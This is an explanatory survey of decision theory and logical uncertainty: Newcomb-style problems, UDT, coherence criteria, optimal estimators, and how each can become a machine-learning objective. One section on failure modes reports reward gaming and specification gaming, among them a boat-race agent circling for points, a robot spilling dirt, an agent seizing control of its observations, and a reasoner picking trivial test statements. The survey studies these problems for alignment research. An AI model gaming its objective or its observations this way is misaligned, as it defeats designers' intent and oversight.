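# Turning decision theory and logical uncertainty into criteria that machine learning can optimise

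## Background: from a philosophical answer to something a learner can be scored on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among the acts available to it, given what it believes and wants. Probability theory, read as an account of rational belief, covers how strongly the agent should believe things and how it should revise those beliefs as evidence comes in. The two work well together for everyday problems but have trouble in two cases. In the first, the world responds to how the agent chooses as well as to the act it performs, for instance because someone has studied the agent and predicted its choice. In the second, the agent is unsure of a mathematical fact only because it has not had time to do the calculation.

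Philosophers have worked on both problems for decades, and some AI theorists have since joined them. Most of their work describes ideal reasoners. A learning algorithm can't use such a description, because it needs a number that it can compute from the available data and then raise or lower. Turning the description into such a number takes mathematical work and usually loses part of the original idea.

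### Newcomb's problem and three ways to choose

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example of a world that responds to how one chooses, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and the opaque box contains the million only if the forecast was one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

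| What the predictor forecast | Agent takes only the opaque box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 1,000,000 dollars | 1,001,000 dollars |
| Two-boxing | nothing | 1,000 dollars |

Two-boxing pays 1,000 dollars more than one-boxing, whatever the forecast was. Yet nearly everyone who one-boxes gets a million dollars, while nearly all two-boxers get only a thousand.

Altair, in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, shows that the rival theories can share a single formula. Each picks the act $a$ with the highest expected utility over outcomes $o$:

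$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o \mid a)$$

They differ only in how they compute $P(o \mid a)$, the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the act.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability, so the agent picks the act that would be the best news. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars. An agent that follows EDT therefore one-boxes, and it would do so at any predictor accuracy above 50.05 percent.

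Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent evaluates an act only by its effects. The predictor decided whether to fill the box before the agent began to deliberate, so the probability $q$ that the million is there must be the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$ and two-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$, which is larger for every $q$. Altair describes this calculation in a causal graph as cutting the arrows into the agent's decision, setting the decision directly, and working out the effects.

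The usual complaint against CDT is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem is an odd case that rewards irrationality. Some also grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that a rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, but they still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational when the moment comes. So a good part of the disagreement is about whether to evaluate the act or the disposition behind it. This can look like a verbal dispute when the agent is a person, but it matters more for a machine because whoever writes or trains the program is choosing a disposition.

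EDT also handles some cases badly. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an AI that trades on the stock market and assigns a 0.4 percent chance to a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the AI perfectly from its source code. The researcher sends a message asking for 100 million dollars in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. An agent that follows EDT and receives the message pays because paying would be good news about the scandal, although it does nothing to prevent one. Before any message arrives, an AI disposed to pay has an expected loss of 100.2 million dollars (100 million in the 99.6 percent of cases without a scandal, 150 million in the others). An AI disposed to refuse has an expected loss of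 0.6 million. CDT gets this case right but fails in another case from the same paper, in which a researcher will release a costly computer virus only against agents sure to pay to stop it, and an agent that follows CDT pays.

The averages in the blackmail case score whole dispositions, and updateless decision theory (UDT) takes that as its starting point. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, sketched the idea, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out a later version as a formula. Before looking at any input, the agent computes for every possible policy $f$ (a mapping from inputs to outputs)

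$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\, U(E)$$

where $E$ ranges over the ways the world might run and $M(f,E)$ is the probability of $E$ if the agent implements $f$. It finds the policy with the highest value and from then on returns whatever that policy prescribes for the input it receives. In Newcomb's problem this leads to one-boxing, because the forecast varies with the policy.

EDT and UDT can recommend different actions when an agent observes something before it acts. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009 according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor gives 10,000 dollars to any agent that would have handed over 100 dollars on heads. Suppose the coin lands heads and the predictor asks for the 100 dollars. A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars,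 compared with zero for refusing. UDT agents pay, while CDT and EDT agents refuse, although the latter two would have welcomed the arrangement before the toss, as the LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out.

Many philosophers find this perverse, since the agent who pays already knows that it will get nothing back. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay on a close relative of UDT, supports this objection with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Because the agent can see the million, it knows that taking both boxes guarantees 1,000 dollars more. The essay holds that this is the rational choice, even though almost everyone who makes it leaves with only 1,000 dollars. No experiment will settle that disagreement, but the designers of a particular machine can decide which quantity they want to be large.

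### Uncertainty about facts that logic has already settled

In UDT, the value of a policy depends on what the predictor will compute when it analyses the agent, and the agent usually cannot finish that computation before it has to act. Dai's first description of UDT assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about such computations, without specifying how, and called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem. A theory of choice in these cases therefore needs a theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already makes true or false but that the reasoner has not had time to settle.

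Take the 10^100th binary digit of pi. It is either 0 or 1, no coin toss comes into it, and nobody knows which. A sensible person with no way to compute it would assign probability 1/2 to each. Ordinary probability theory forbids this. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the argument for a decimal digit, and it carries over directly. Let $\varphi$ be the claim that the digit is 1, and suppose that $\varphi$ is true. Then arithmetic proves it, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies $\varphi$. The laws of probability require that

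$$\text{if } A \Rightarrow B, \text{ then } \Pr(A) \le \Pr(B)$$

and so the reasoner must be at least as sure of $\varphi$ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If $\varphi$ is false, the same argument applied to its negation forces the probability of $\varphi$ down to 0. There is no room for 1/2.

The problem comes from logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. This assumption does little harm when the uncertainty is about the outside world. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast two people looking at a computer. One does not know what input the computer received and can learn it only by observation. The other knows the program and the input but has not worked out the output, and can make progress by thinking. Bayes' theorem describes how the first person should learn but does not help the second.

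A limited reasoner cannot always obey the laws of probability by trying harder, because obeying them takes computation, as Critch and Krueger (2020) observe in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Two logically equivalent statements must get the same probability, but discovering that they are equivalent may require an enormous proof. Any account of good belief for real machines must therefore allow some violations, and the difficulty is deciding which ones to allow.

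### What a learning algorithm needs

A learning algorithm adjusts the parameters of a model, or the entries of a policy, to improve a score. For this to work, the score has to be computable in finite time from finite data, and the information it depends on, such as the right answer or the payoff, has to arrive while the algorithm can still use it. The algorithm also needs a search procedure, such as gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score. The score has to vary with the parameters in a way that the procedure can use to find improvements.

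Three kinds of score recur in this literature. A loss measures error, and lower is better. For a model $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ and $n$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a single answer. Reward measures how well things went for an agent that acts over time. An agent with policy $\pi$ that receives reward $r_t$ at step $t$ tries to maximise

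$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Regret compares what a learner earned with what some stated benchmark would have earned, here $r_t^{*}$ at step $t$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{*} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

A learner can often compute its loss or reward, but regret compares its reward with what a benchmark policy would have earned, and nobody ran that policy. The dispute about Newcomb's problem is over what "would have earned" means. Suppose an agent two-boxes a hundred times against a perfect predictor and collects 100,000 dollars, and the benchmark is "always one-box". If the contents of the boxes are held fixed, the benchmark would have opened a hundred empty boxes, so the agent's regret is −100,000 dollars. If the predictor responds to the benchmark instead, the benchmark would have earned 100 million dollars, and the same formula gives a regret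 of 99.9 million.

### Requirement, criterion and training objective

Philosophical requirements, formal criteria and training objectives are easy to confuse. A philosophical requirement states in ordinary language what good reasoning or good choice involves. A formal criterion is a mathematical condition that defines which reasoners or agents count as good, but it need not indicate how to build one. A training objective is a quantity that can be computed from finite data and that an algorithm can raise or lower.

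For beliefs about uncertain events, all three exist and fit together fairly well. The requirement is that a forecaster's confidence should match how often the predicted events happen, so about 70 percent of the things they call 70 percent likely should happen. Statisticians call this calibration, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace the idea back at least to Pascal.

The criterion that does the work is a proper scoring rule, a penalty that a forecaster minimises on average only by reporting its actual degree of belief. The logarithmic penalty is one. If $y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, a forecast $p$ costs

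$$\ell(p, y) = -\,y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

If the event has probability $q$, the expected penalty is $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is $(p-q)/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. The derivative is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so only the forecast $p = q$ minimises the expected penalty.

Averaging the penalty over a dataset gives log loss, a training objective that gradient descent can reduce. Developers pretrain language models on it, with the next word (or piece of a word) as the event to forecast.

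In an example from Dai's post, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and a program must state the probability of red before each draw. The program that maximises the average logarithmic score answers with the share of red balls among those left in the urn. This is what Bayesian reasoning prescribes, though nobody has told the program to reason that way. Dai notes that brute force would get close, by generating random functions from histories to forecasts, scoring each many times, and keeping the best. Over all ten draws, the right answers score a total of −7.98 in base-2 logarithms, whatever the order of the draws, while a program that always says 1/2 scores −10. The second program is still well calibrated, since half the balls are red, so the scoring rule is stricter than calibration alone, which is desirable here.

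Even in this favourable case, training may not produce the right forecast. Honest forecasting is proven to minimise the expected penalty, but the algorithm has only a finite sample to learn from, and a large enough model can reduce its loss on that sample to nearly zero by memorising it. The model may also be unable to represent the right forecast. Statisticians understand these gaps well and can measure them, for example by testing the model on data it has not seen. The corresponding gaps are much wider for logical uncertainty and for Newcomb's problem.

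### Where the project came from

Well before the current work, Russell and Subramanian argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that ideal rationality is the wrong target for machines. Choosing the best act takes computation, and computation takes time, so no agent can be perfectly rational outside trivial environments. They proposed judging programs instead of acts. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program on the same hardware would do better in the same environment. A designer can at least hope to meet this standard, and Russell and Subramanian constructed provable examples for a simple class of machines, including a model of an automated mail-sorting facility.

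The pairing of decision theory with logical uncertainty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), listed both among the problems researchers should solve before anyone builds a machine smarter than people. They argued that testing alone would not justify trust in such a machine, because the machine would meet situations its designers had never imagined. Designers would need to know precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why that system should be expected to solve it.

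Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play in terms of a tree of moves and a search back through it. No computer could build the full tree, but programmers could use the description to understand what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of intelligence in general. In terms close to those of machine learning, they asked for a "scoring metric" for how well an agent would achieve a set of goals. They cited a 2007 measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter as the right type of thing, though too simple in its assumptions.

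The agenda's goal was a criterion, in the sense used here. In their 2015 paper, Soares and Fallenstein said explicitly that nobody could run the ideal decision procedure they were looking for. Its purpose was to show that someone understood the problem. Turning such a criterion into a training objective is a separate step, which the agenda mostly left for later. The agenda also acknowledged that in many fields application has come before theory, and that systems using plain causal reasoning might become smarter than people without any of this work. People have disagreed ever since about whether the work is worth doing.

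### How the conversion can fail

Sometimes there is no computable score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a later survey of MIRI's problems, notes that no computable probability distribution can be consistent with a sufficiently rich theory, so no program can be perfectly coherent, however fast it runs. In 2013, Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive set of starting probabilities for logical sentences, but within the year Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computation could approximate it. Other criteria can be computed in principle but may be infeasible in practice. UDT compares every policy with every other, so an agent that sees ten bits and answers with one bit must compare 2^1024 policies, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

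A score can be easy to define even when the feedback needed to compute it is missing. Log loss works for digits of pi that someone has computed, and a forecaster too weak to work them out does best by answering 1/2, as it should. But nobody is going to compute the 10^100th digit, and some statements have neither a proof nor a refutation, so forecasts about them can't be scored this way. Decisions also lack feedback. As Soares and Fallenstein stress, a deterministic agent takes exactly one of its available actions. Its data therefore don't show what the others would have led to. Under EDT, the value of an action the agent is certain not to take is undefined, because it depends on probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero.

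Guarantees that hold only in the infinite limit are of little use to an engineer with a fixed amount of computation. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a reasoner considers two incompatible claims about a program's output, that it is 0 and that it is 1. The reasoner could assign 100 percent probability to each until it can run the program, correct itself then, and still count as coherent in the limit. Their own criterion, logical induction, is much stronger, but they describe the algorithm that meets it as impractical, with guarantees that either are asymptotic with poor bounds or hold only in the limit. Critch and Krueger add that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation the reasoner will need for a particular task.

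Finally, an optimiser can satisfy the score in a way its designers did not intend. The MIRI agenda recounts an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002. They used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit, and it produced one that turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Critch and Krueger mention a learning system that was meant to win a boat race but drove in circles collecting points, and a hypothetical cleaning robot, rewarded for the dirt it picks up, that spills dirt in order to pick it up again. Soares and Fallenstein expected the same problem with Legg and Hutter's measure. It scores an agent on what the agent observes, so a very capable agent could do well by seizing control of its own observations. Scores for beliefs can also be gamed, since a reasoner that chooses which mathematical statements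 it is graded on can earn a perfect log loss by choosing only trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 2.

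## First attempts to score beliefs about unproved statements

The obvious way to train a program to reason about mathematics is to have it assign probabilities to a large set of statements, wait until someone proves or refutes them, and penalise it with a proper scoring rule. This works well for some questions but gives no guidance on others. Between 2012 and 2016, a few theorists proposed criteria that went further.

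### Training on statements that someone settles

A common choice of penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). Take the binary digits that a pseudorandom generator produces. Each digit is fixed, and anyone with enough time could compute it. To a reasoner without the time they look like coin flips, and since half of them are 1, a constant forecast $q$ has an average loss of

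$$\tfrac12(1-q)^2 + \tfrac12 q^2 = 0.25 + (q-0.5)^2$$

A forecast of 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.25, a forecast of 0.9 gives 0.41, and certainty gives 0.5. A reasoner that can compute the digits forecasts each one correctly and has zero loss. The same loss therefore favours computing the digits when that is feasible and forecasting 0.5 when it is not.

The logarithmic penalty leads to the same forecasts as the Brier loss, but it has no upper limit, whereas the Brier loss never exceeds 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that a forecaster that gives probability zero to something that turns out to be true gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

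*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) gives the example of a car passing with the number plate 7614829 and a friend offering ten to one that the number is composite. About 6 percent of numbers that size are prime. This one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, giving about 22 percent. At ten to one, betting on "prime" is a good decision, although the bet loses because the number is 271 × 28,099.

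The best forecast for any single statement is its truth value, which a program can output by luck. For example, a program that answers "composite" to everything gets a perfect score on any composite number. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, concludes that only a method of forecasting, applied to a whole class of questions, is worth scoring. Scoring the method by its worst case doesn't help, because a program that always outputs 1/2 never has a loss above 0.25, and another program can only beat that if its forecasts are always on the correct side of 1/2. Rounding such forecasts would solve the problem exactly. The remaining option is to score the average loss over a distribution of questions, which someone has to choose.

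Even then, the objective covers only part of mathematics, because open statements, such as the claim that an odd perfect number exists, contribute nothing to the loss. The settled statements are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 programs for an hour each to see which ones halt. Say 400 halt within the hour, 50 more would halt eventually, and 550 never will. Running a program can only confirm that it halts, so the training set contains 400 statements, all of them true. A predictor gets zero loss on this set by always forecasting 1. On the remaining 600 programs, that forecast has an average loss of about 0.92, compared with about 0.08 for a constant forecast of 1/12.

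Delayed results also make it hard to rank forecasters by their total loss. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study a learner that watches small computations finish and forecasts larger ones, whose results arrive later and later. They model this with fair coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on, and must make all their predictions about a coin before seeing it. The correct forecast is always 0.5, but a gambler who always forecasts heads with certainty can temporarily score better. If the first three coins land tails and the fourth lands heads, then after 1,111 predictions the gambler has a total loss of 111 and the correct forecaster has a loss of about 278. If the next coin lands tails, the order reverses. The ranking never settles, and no forecaster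 can drive its average regret to zero against both this gambler and one that always forecasts tails.

Their remedy, an algorithm called EvOp, chooses among a pool of forecasters. It compares two forecasters only on a sparse series of predictions, each made after the previous one's result is known, so a lucky guess about one coin toss counts only once. If some forecaster in the pool gives the true probabilities for a series of questions, and all the results eventually arrive, EvOp's forecasts converge to that forecaster's. But the algorithm discards most of the data, and Garrabrant and colleagues write that to call their bounds on its speed weak "is an understatement". EvOp also offers no guarantee when the pool contains only good but imperfect forecasters.

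Mathematics lacks the true probabilities built into the coin model. Saying what a forecaster should converge to therefore requires a separate criterion for good beliefs about fixed facts.

### Coherence

The oldest candidate, which goes back to work by Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964, is that probabilities should respect the logical relations between statements. Fix a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. An assignment $P$ of probabilities to its sentences is coherent if

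$$P(\varphi)=1 \text{ for every provable } \varphi, \qquad P(\varphi)=0 \text{ for every refutable } \varphi,$$

$$P(\varphi) = P(\varphi \wedge \psi) + P(\varphi \wedge \neg\psi) \text{ for all } \varphi, \psi$$

It follows that a statement and its negation have probabilities that sum to 1, and that provably equivalent statements have equal probabilities.

A coherent assignment of probabilities describes a reasoner that has already worked out everything its theory can prove. This includes every digit of pi, however remote, because the record of a finished computation amounts to a proof of its result. Only statements that the theory can neither prove nor refute can have probabilities between 0 and 1. Gaifman showed that a coherent assignment is equivalent to a weighting over all the consistent ways of deciding those statements.

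No program can be perfectly coherent, so in 2012 Abram Demski proposed the weaker goal of coherence in the limit and gave an algorithm that achieves it by repeatedly revising its probabilities. But this goal doesn't constrain the probabilities a program assigns to the possible values of a digit before it has computed that digit, which is when a forecast is useful.

### The Benford test

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015), Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues started with a series of questions that had an obviously sensible answer and asked which algorithms would reach it within a fixed time limit.

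The Benford test uses statements of the form "the first digit of $3\uparrow^n 3$ is a 1". The arrows stand for repeated operations, each built by iterating the one before. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so $3\uparrow 3 = 27$. Two arrows give $3^{27}$, which is about 7.6 trillion, and three arrows give a tower of threes 7.6 trillion levels high. Probably nobody will ever find out whether the statement is true for $n = 3$. But all these numbers are powers of 3, and the leading digits of the powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, so a 1 comes first with frequency $\log_{10} 2$, or about 30.1 percent. An algorithm passes the test if its probabilities for these statements converge to that value.

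A programmer could pass by writing 0.301 into the code, so Garrabrant and colleagues generalised the test. The figure of 30.1 percent is right only if no quick method can pick out a subset of the statements in which the frequency is different. Take an infinite set of provable or refutable sentences whose members a program can recognise quickly. They define it as an irreducible pattern with probability $p$ if, for some constant $c$, every program $W$ that quickly selects a subset satisfies

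$$|r(m,W) - p| < \frac{c\,k(W)\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $r(m,W)$ is the share of provable sentences among the first $m$ that $W$ selects, for $m \ge 3$, and $k(W)$ is the length of $W$ in bits. The right-hand side is roughly how far this share would stray from $p$ if the truth values came from independent flips of a biased coin. An algorithm passes the generalised test if its probabilities converge to $p$ on every irreducible pattern.

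They also gave an algorithm that passes. To assign a probability to sentence number $N$, it considers the candidate values $0, 1/N, 2/N, \ldots, 1$ and looks for short programs $X$ that pick out a reference class containing the sentence. It tests each class against other short programs $Y$ that narrow it down. Let $F$ be the share of true sentences among the $Q$ members of the narrowed class that a proof search has settled. A candidate $P$ then receives the penalty

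$$B(X,Y,P) = \max\left(k(X),\ \frac{|F-P|\sqrt{Q}}{k(Y)\sqrt{\log\log Q}}\right)$$

and the algorithm returns the $P$ that minimises $\max_Y \min_X B$. A poor candidate is one that a short $Y$ can contradict with plenty of data, unless some other short $X$ accounts for the discrepancy. The algorithm goes through each class in order and stops counting at the first sentence the search can't settle, so it avoids the bias in the halting example, where only the easy cases enter the sample.

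With a time limit of $T(N)$ on each program it simulates, the algorithm runs in time proportional to $T(N)N^4\log T(N)$. That overhead is modest in theory, but the guarantee holds only in the limit. It is plausible but unproved that the numbers $3\uparrow^n 3$ form an irreducible pattern.

The test also does little to constrain how beliefs fit together. If a statement is provable, the algorithm's probabilities converge to 1 along the sequence formed by repeatedly adding double negations to it. If the axioms leave the statement undecided, the probabilities may not converge at all. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could both pass the test and become coherent in the limit.

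### Inductive coherence

A second group, which shared Garrabrant and Demski with the first, strengthened coherence so that it would apply before the proofs come in. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, consider a program that outputs a probability $M_n(\varphi)$ for each sentence at each stage $n$. They also consider sequences of sentences that are easy to write down, meaning that some program produces the $n$th sentence in time polynomial in $n$ (bounded by a fixed power of $n$). The truth of the sentences may be very hard to establish. The program is inductively coherent if, for all such sequences:

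1. $M_n(\bot) \to 0$, where $\bot$ is a contradiction.
2. $M_n(\varphi_n)$ converges whenever each $\varphi_n$ provably implies $\varphi_{n+1}$.
3. $M_n(\varphi_n) + M_n(\psi_n) + M_n(\chi_n) \to 1$ whenever it is provable, for every $n$, that exactly one of the three sentences is true.

Most of the definition's strength comes from the last condition. Suppose that $\varphi_n$ and $\psi_n$ are provably equivalent for every $n$, but that the length of the shortest proof grows faster than exponentially in $n$. Exactly one of $\varphi_n$, $\neg\varphi_n$ and $\bot$ is true, and so is exactly one of $\psi_n$, $\neg\varphi_n$ and $\bot$. Applying the condition to both triples and subtracting gives $M_n(\varphi_n) - M_n(\psi_n) \to 0$. The program therefore eventually gives the two statements nearly equal probabilities, possibly long before it can prove them equivalent. By a similar argument, if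 a fast method can list true claims about computations, the program's probabilities for those claims approach 1 as the list goes on. Repeating one sentence forever also counts as an easy sequence, so inductive coherence implies coherence in the limit.

The algorithm that satisfies the criterion is a variant of Demski's. At stage $n$ it starts with the first $n$ axioms and draws $2^n$ random strings of $2^n$ bits. It runs each string as a program for $2^n$ steps and reads the output as a list of sentences. It then searches proofs of length up to $2^n$ for a contradiction between the list and what it has accepted so far, and accepts the list if it finds none. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the algorithm ends up accepting it.

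This works because a program listing a given series of theorems has some fixed length, so as the number of random strings grows, it becomes nearly certain that one of them begins with that program. Its output can't contradict anything consistent with the axioms, and longer proof searches expose the inconsistent lists that might have blocked it. The method requires an enormous amount of computation. At stage 5, an exact calculation already averages over $2^{1024}$ possible draws of 32 strings of 32 bits and searches for contradictions in each. The criterion limits how many stages it takes to pick up a pattern, but not how long each stage lasts.

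Inductive coherence has the opposite weakness to the Benford test. Garrabrant and colleagues note that it does not require the program to assign 10 percent probability to the claim that a remote decimal digit of pi is a 7. It ensures that the probabilities of the ten possible digits sum to about 1 in the limit, which they could do with all the weight on a wrong digit. At the time, the group did not know how to combine the two criteria. This work led to logical induction, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents as a single criterion that implies many such properties.

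### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Kosoy returned to the Brier score and asked for the best achievable loss. In ordinary statistics, the expected value of an unknown quantity, given what one has observed, is the estimate with the smallest average squared error among all estimates that use only those observations. Kosoy replaces the limit on observations with a limit on computation. Let $D^k$ be a probability distribution over questions of size $k$, and let $f(x)$ be 1 if the answer to question $x$ is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time program $P$ is an optimal estimator if, for every other polynomial-time program $Q$,

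$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^k}\big[(P(x)-f(x))^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^k}\big[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(k)$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ shrinks faster than $1/k^d$ for every $d$. Other versions of the definition allow a larger error term, or give the programs random bits and "advice", an extra string for each problem size that nobody has to know how to compute.

A version of the pseudorandom digit example can be proved under a standard assumption from cryptography. A one-way function $g$ is easy to compute and hard to invert. An estimator is given $g(x)$ and $y$, where $x$ and $y$ are random strings of $k$ bits, and must estimate the probability that the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd. If $g$ is one-to-one, always answering 1/2, which has a loss of 0.25, is an optimal estimator. A program that beat it by a worthwhile margin could guess whether the number is odd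 noticeably more than half the time, contradicting the assumption that $g$ is hard to invert.

Much of probability theory follows from the definition, under conditions on the error term and the advice. Optimal estimators are calibrated on any sizeable range of forecasts. For two sets of questions that don't overlap, the estimates add as probabilities should. Dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for "B" gives an optimal estimate for "A given B", provided B is not too rare. Two optimal estimators for the same problem differ very little on average.

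Whether an optimal estimator exists depends on what the programs may use. With advice of roughly logarithmic length, Kosoy proves that one exists for any problem whatever, but the proof is not much help to an engineer. The advice for each problem size and time budget is simply the best short program that runs within the budget, and finding that program may be expensive or impossible. The error condition is looser here too. For questions of size $j$ and time budget $k$, the excess error need only satisfy

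$$\sum_{k\ge 2} \frac{\varepsilon(j,k)}{k\log k} \le M \log\log p(j)$$

for some constant $M$ and polynomial $p$. The weights $1/(k\log k)$ add up to infinity, so the excess can't stay above a fixed level at all large budgets, though it may be large at isolated ones.

The other existence result covers problems where a program can efficiently generate typical questions together with unbiased estimates of their answers. The one-way function problem is one of these, since whoever picks $x$ and $y$ can compute both the question and the answer. The estimator generates a training set, runs every program up to a certain length on it, keeps the one with the lowest squared error, and applies that program to the new question. This is ordinary training by minimising a loss, with exhaustive search instead of gradient descent. For programs of up to 30 bits, the construction runs about two billion programs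 on 810,000 examples each. The estimator needs no more advice than the question generator.

For other problems, no optimal estimator exists without advice. Suppose there is only one question of each size, for instance whether the $10^k$th decimal digit of pi is a 7. An optimal estimator must do nearly as well as both a program that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1. One of those programs is exactly right at every size, so the estimator's loss must shrink to zero. The sensible answer of 10 percent therefore fails the criterion, and if no polynomial-time program can compute the digits, every other answer fails too. The Benford test handles such sequences better because it is based on frequencies along the sequence.

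The number plate falls outside the theory for a different reason. Polynomial-time programs can test whether a number is prime, so an optimal estimator has to get nearly every plate right, and a probability of 22 percent is too uncertain. Kosoy suggests a stricter limit on computation for such cases but does not develop the idea.

An average also depends on which questions go into it. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has imagined a paper from around 2100 showing that Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true with probability above 0.99999. MacFie doubts that such a figure can be objective, because someone must choose which class of problems to put the conjecture in, and a different class can give a different number.

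## Finite objectives for logical beliefs: consistency penalties and heuristic estimators

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which others can bet. A reasoner meets the criterion if no trader, meaning an efficiently computable betting strategy, can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a fixed stake. The criterion covers infinitely many traders and endless trading, so running a program for a finite time can't show whether the program meets it. Researchers who want a quantity they can already compute have pursued weaker goals. Some penalise a model for probabilities that contradict one another. Others look for a heuristic estimator, a procedure that estimates a mathematical quantity from incomplete arguments and revises the estimate when given more arguments.

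### Turning a sure profit into a loss

Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation, and will trade at those prices. A bettor sells it two tickets, one that pays a dollar if the statement is true and one that pays a dollar if it is false. The bettor collects 1.20 dollars, pays out exactly 1 dollar, and keeps 20 cents whatever the truth is. If the two probabilities add up to less than 1, the bettor buys both tickets instead. For probabilities $p$ and $q$, the sure profit is

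$$|p + q - 1|$$

Gradient descent can reduce this quantity without anyone finding out whether the statement is true.

The simple version treats all gaps of the same size alike. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 are inconsistent by 0.1, and so are forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, although the second pair is the more serious mistake. (If the negation has one chance in a hundred, the statement should have 99, and the model has made its failure eleven times as likely.) Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore measure the profit in a different kind of market. A trader who moves the price of a statement from $F$ to $p$ earns $\log p - \log F$ if it turns out true and $\log(1-p) - \log(1-F)$ if it turns out false. Their arbitrage measure is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by choosing new prices $p_1, \dots, p_n$ for a group of related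 statements:

$$V = \max_{p}\ \min_{\omega}\ \left[\sum_{i \text{ true in } \omega} \log\frac{p_i}{F_i} \;+\; \sum_{i \text{ false in } \omega} \log\frac{1-p_i}{1-F_i}\right]$$

Here $\omega$ ranges over the logically possible combinations of answers. With forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6, the trader moves both prices to 0.5. One of the two statements is true and earns $\log(0.5/0.6) = -0.182$. The other is false and earns $\log(0.5/0.4) = 0.223$. The total is 0.041 either way. For any statement and its negation the maximum works out to

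$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

which is 0.010 for the pair 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.057 for the pair 0.89 and 0.01.

The trader's profit is also an improvement in logarithmic score, so $V$ is the log loss that the model could have avoided no matter what the answers turn out to be. $V$ measures violations of different logical rules in the same unit, so a developer can add them up.

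### Grading forecasts before the answers arrive

Paleka and colleagues wanted to grade forecasts about events that are still years away. They tested language models on news events, but their checks use only the logical relations between questions, so the same checks would work unchanged on mathematical statements.

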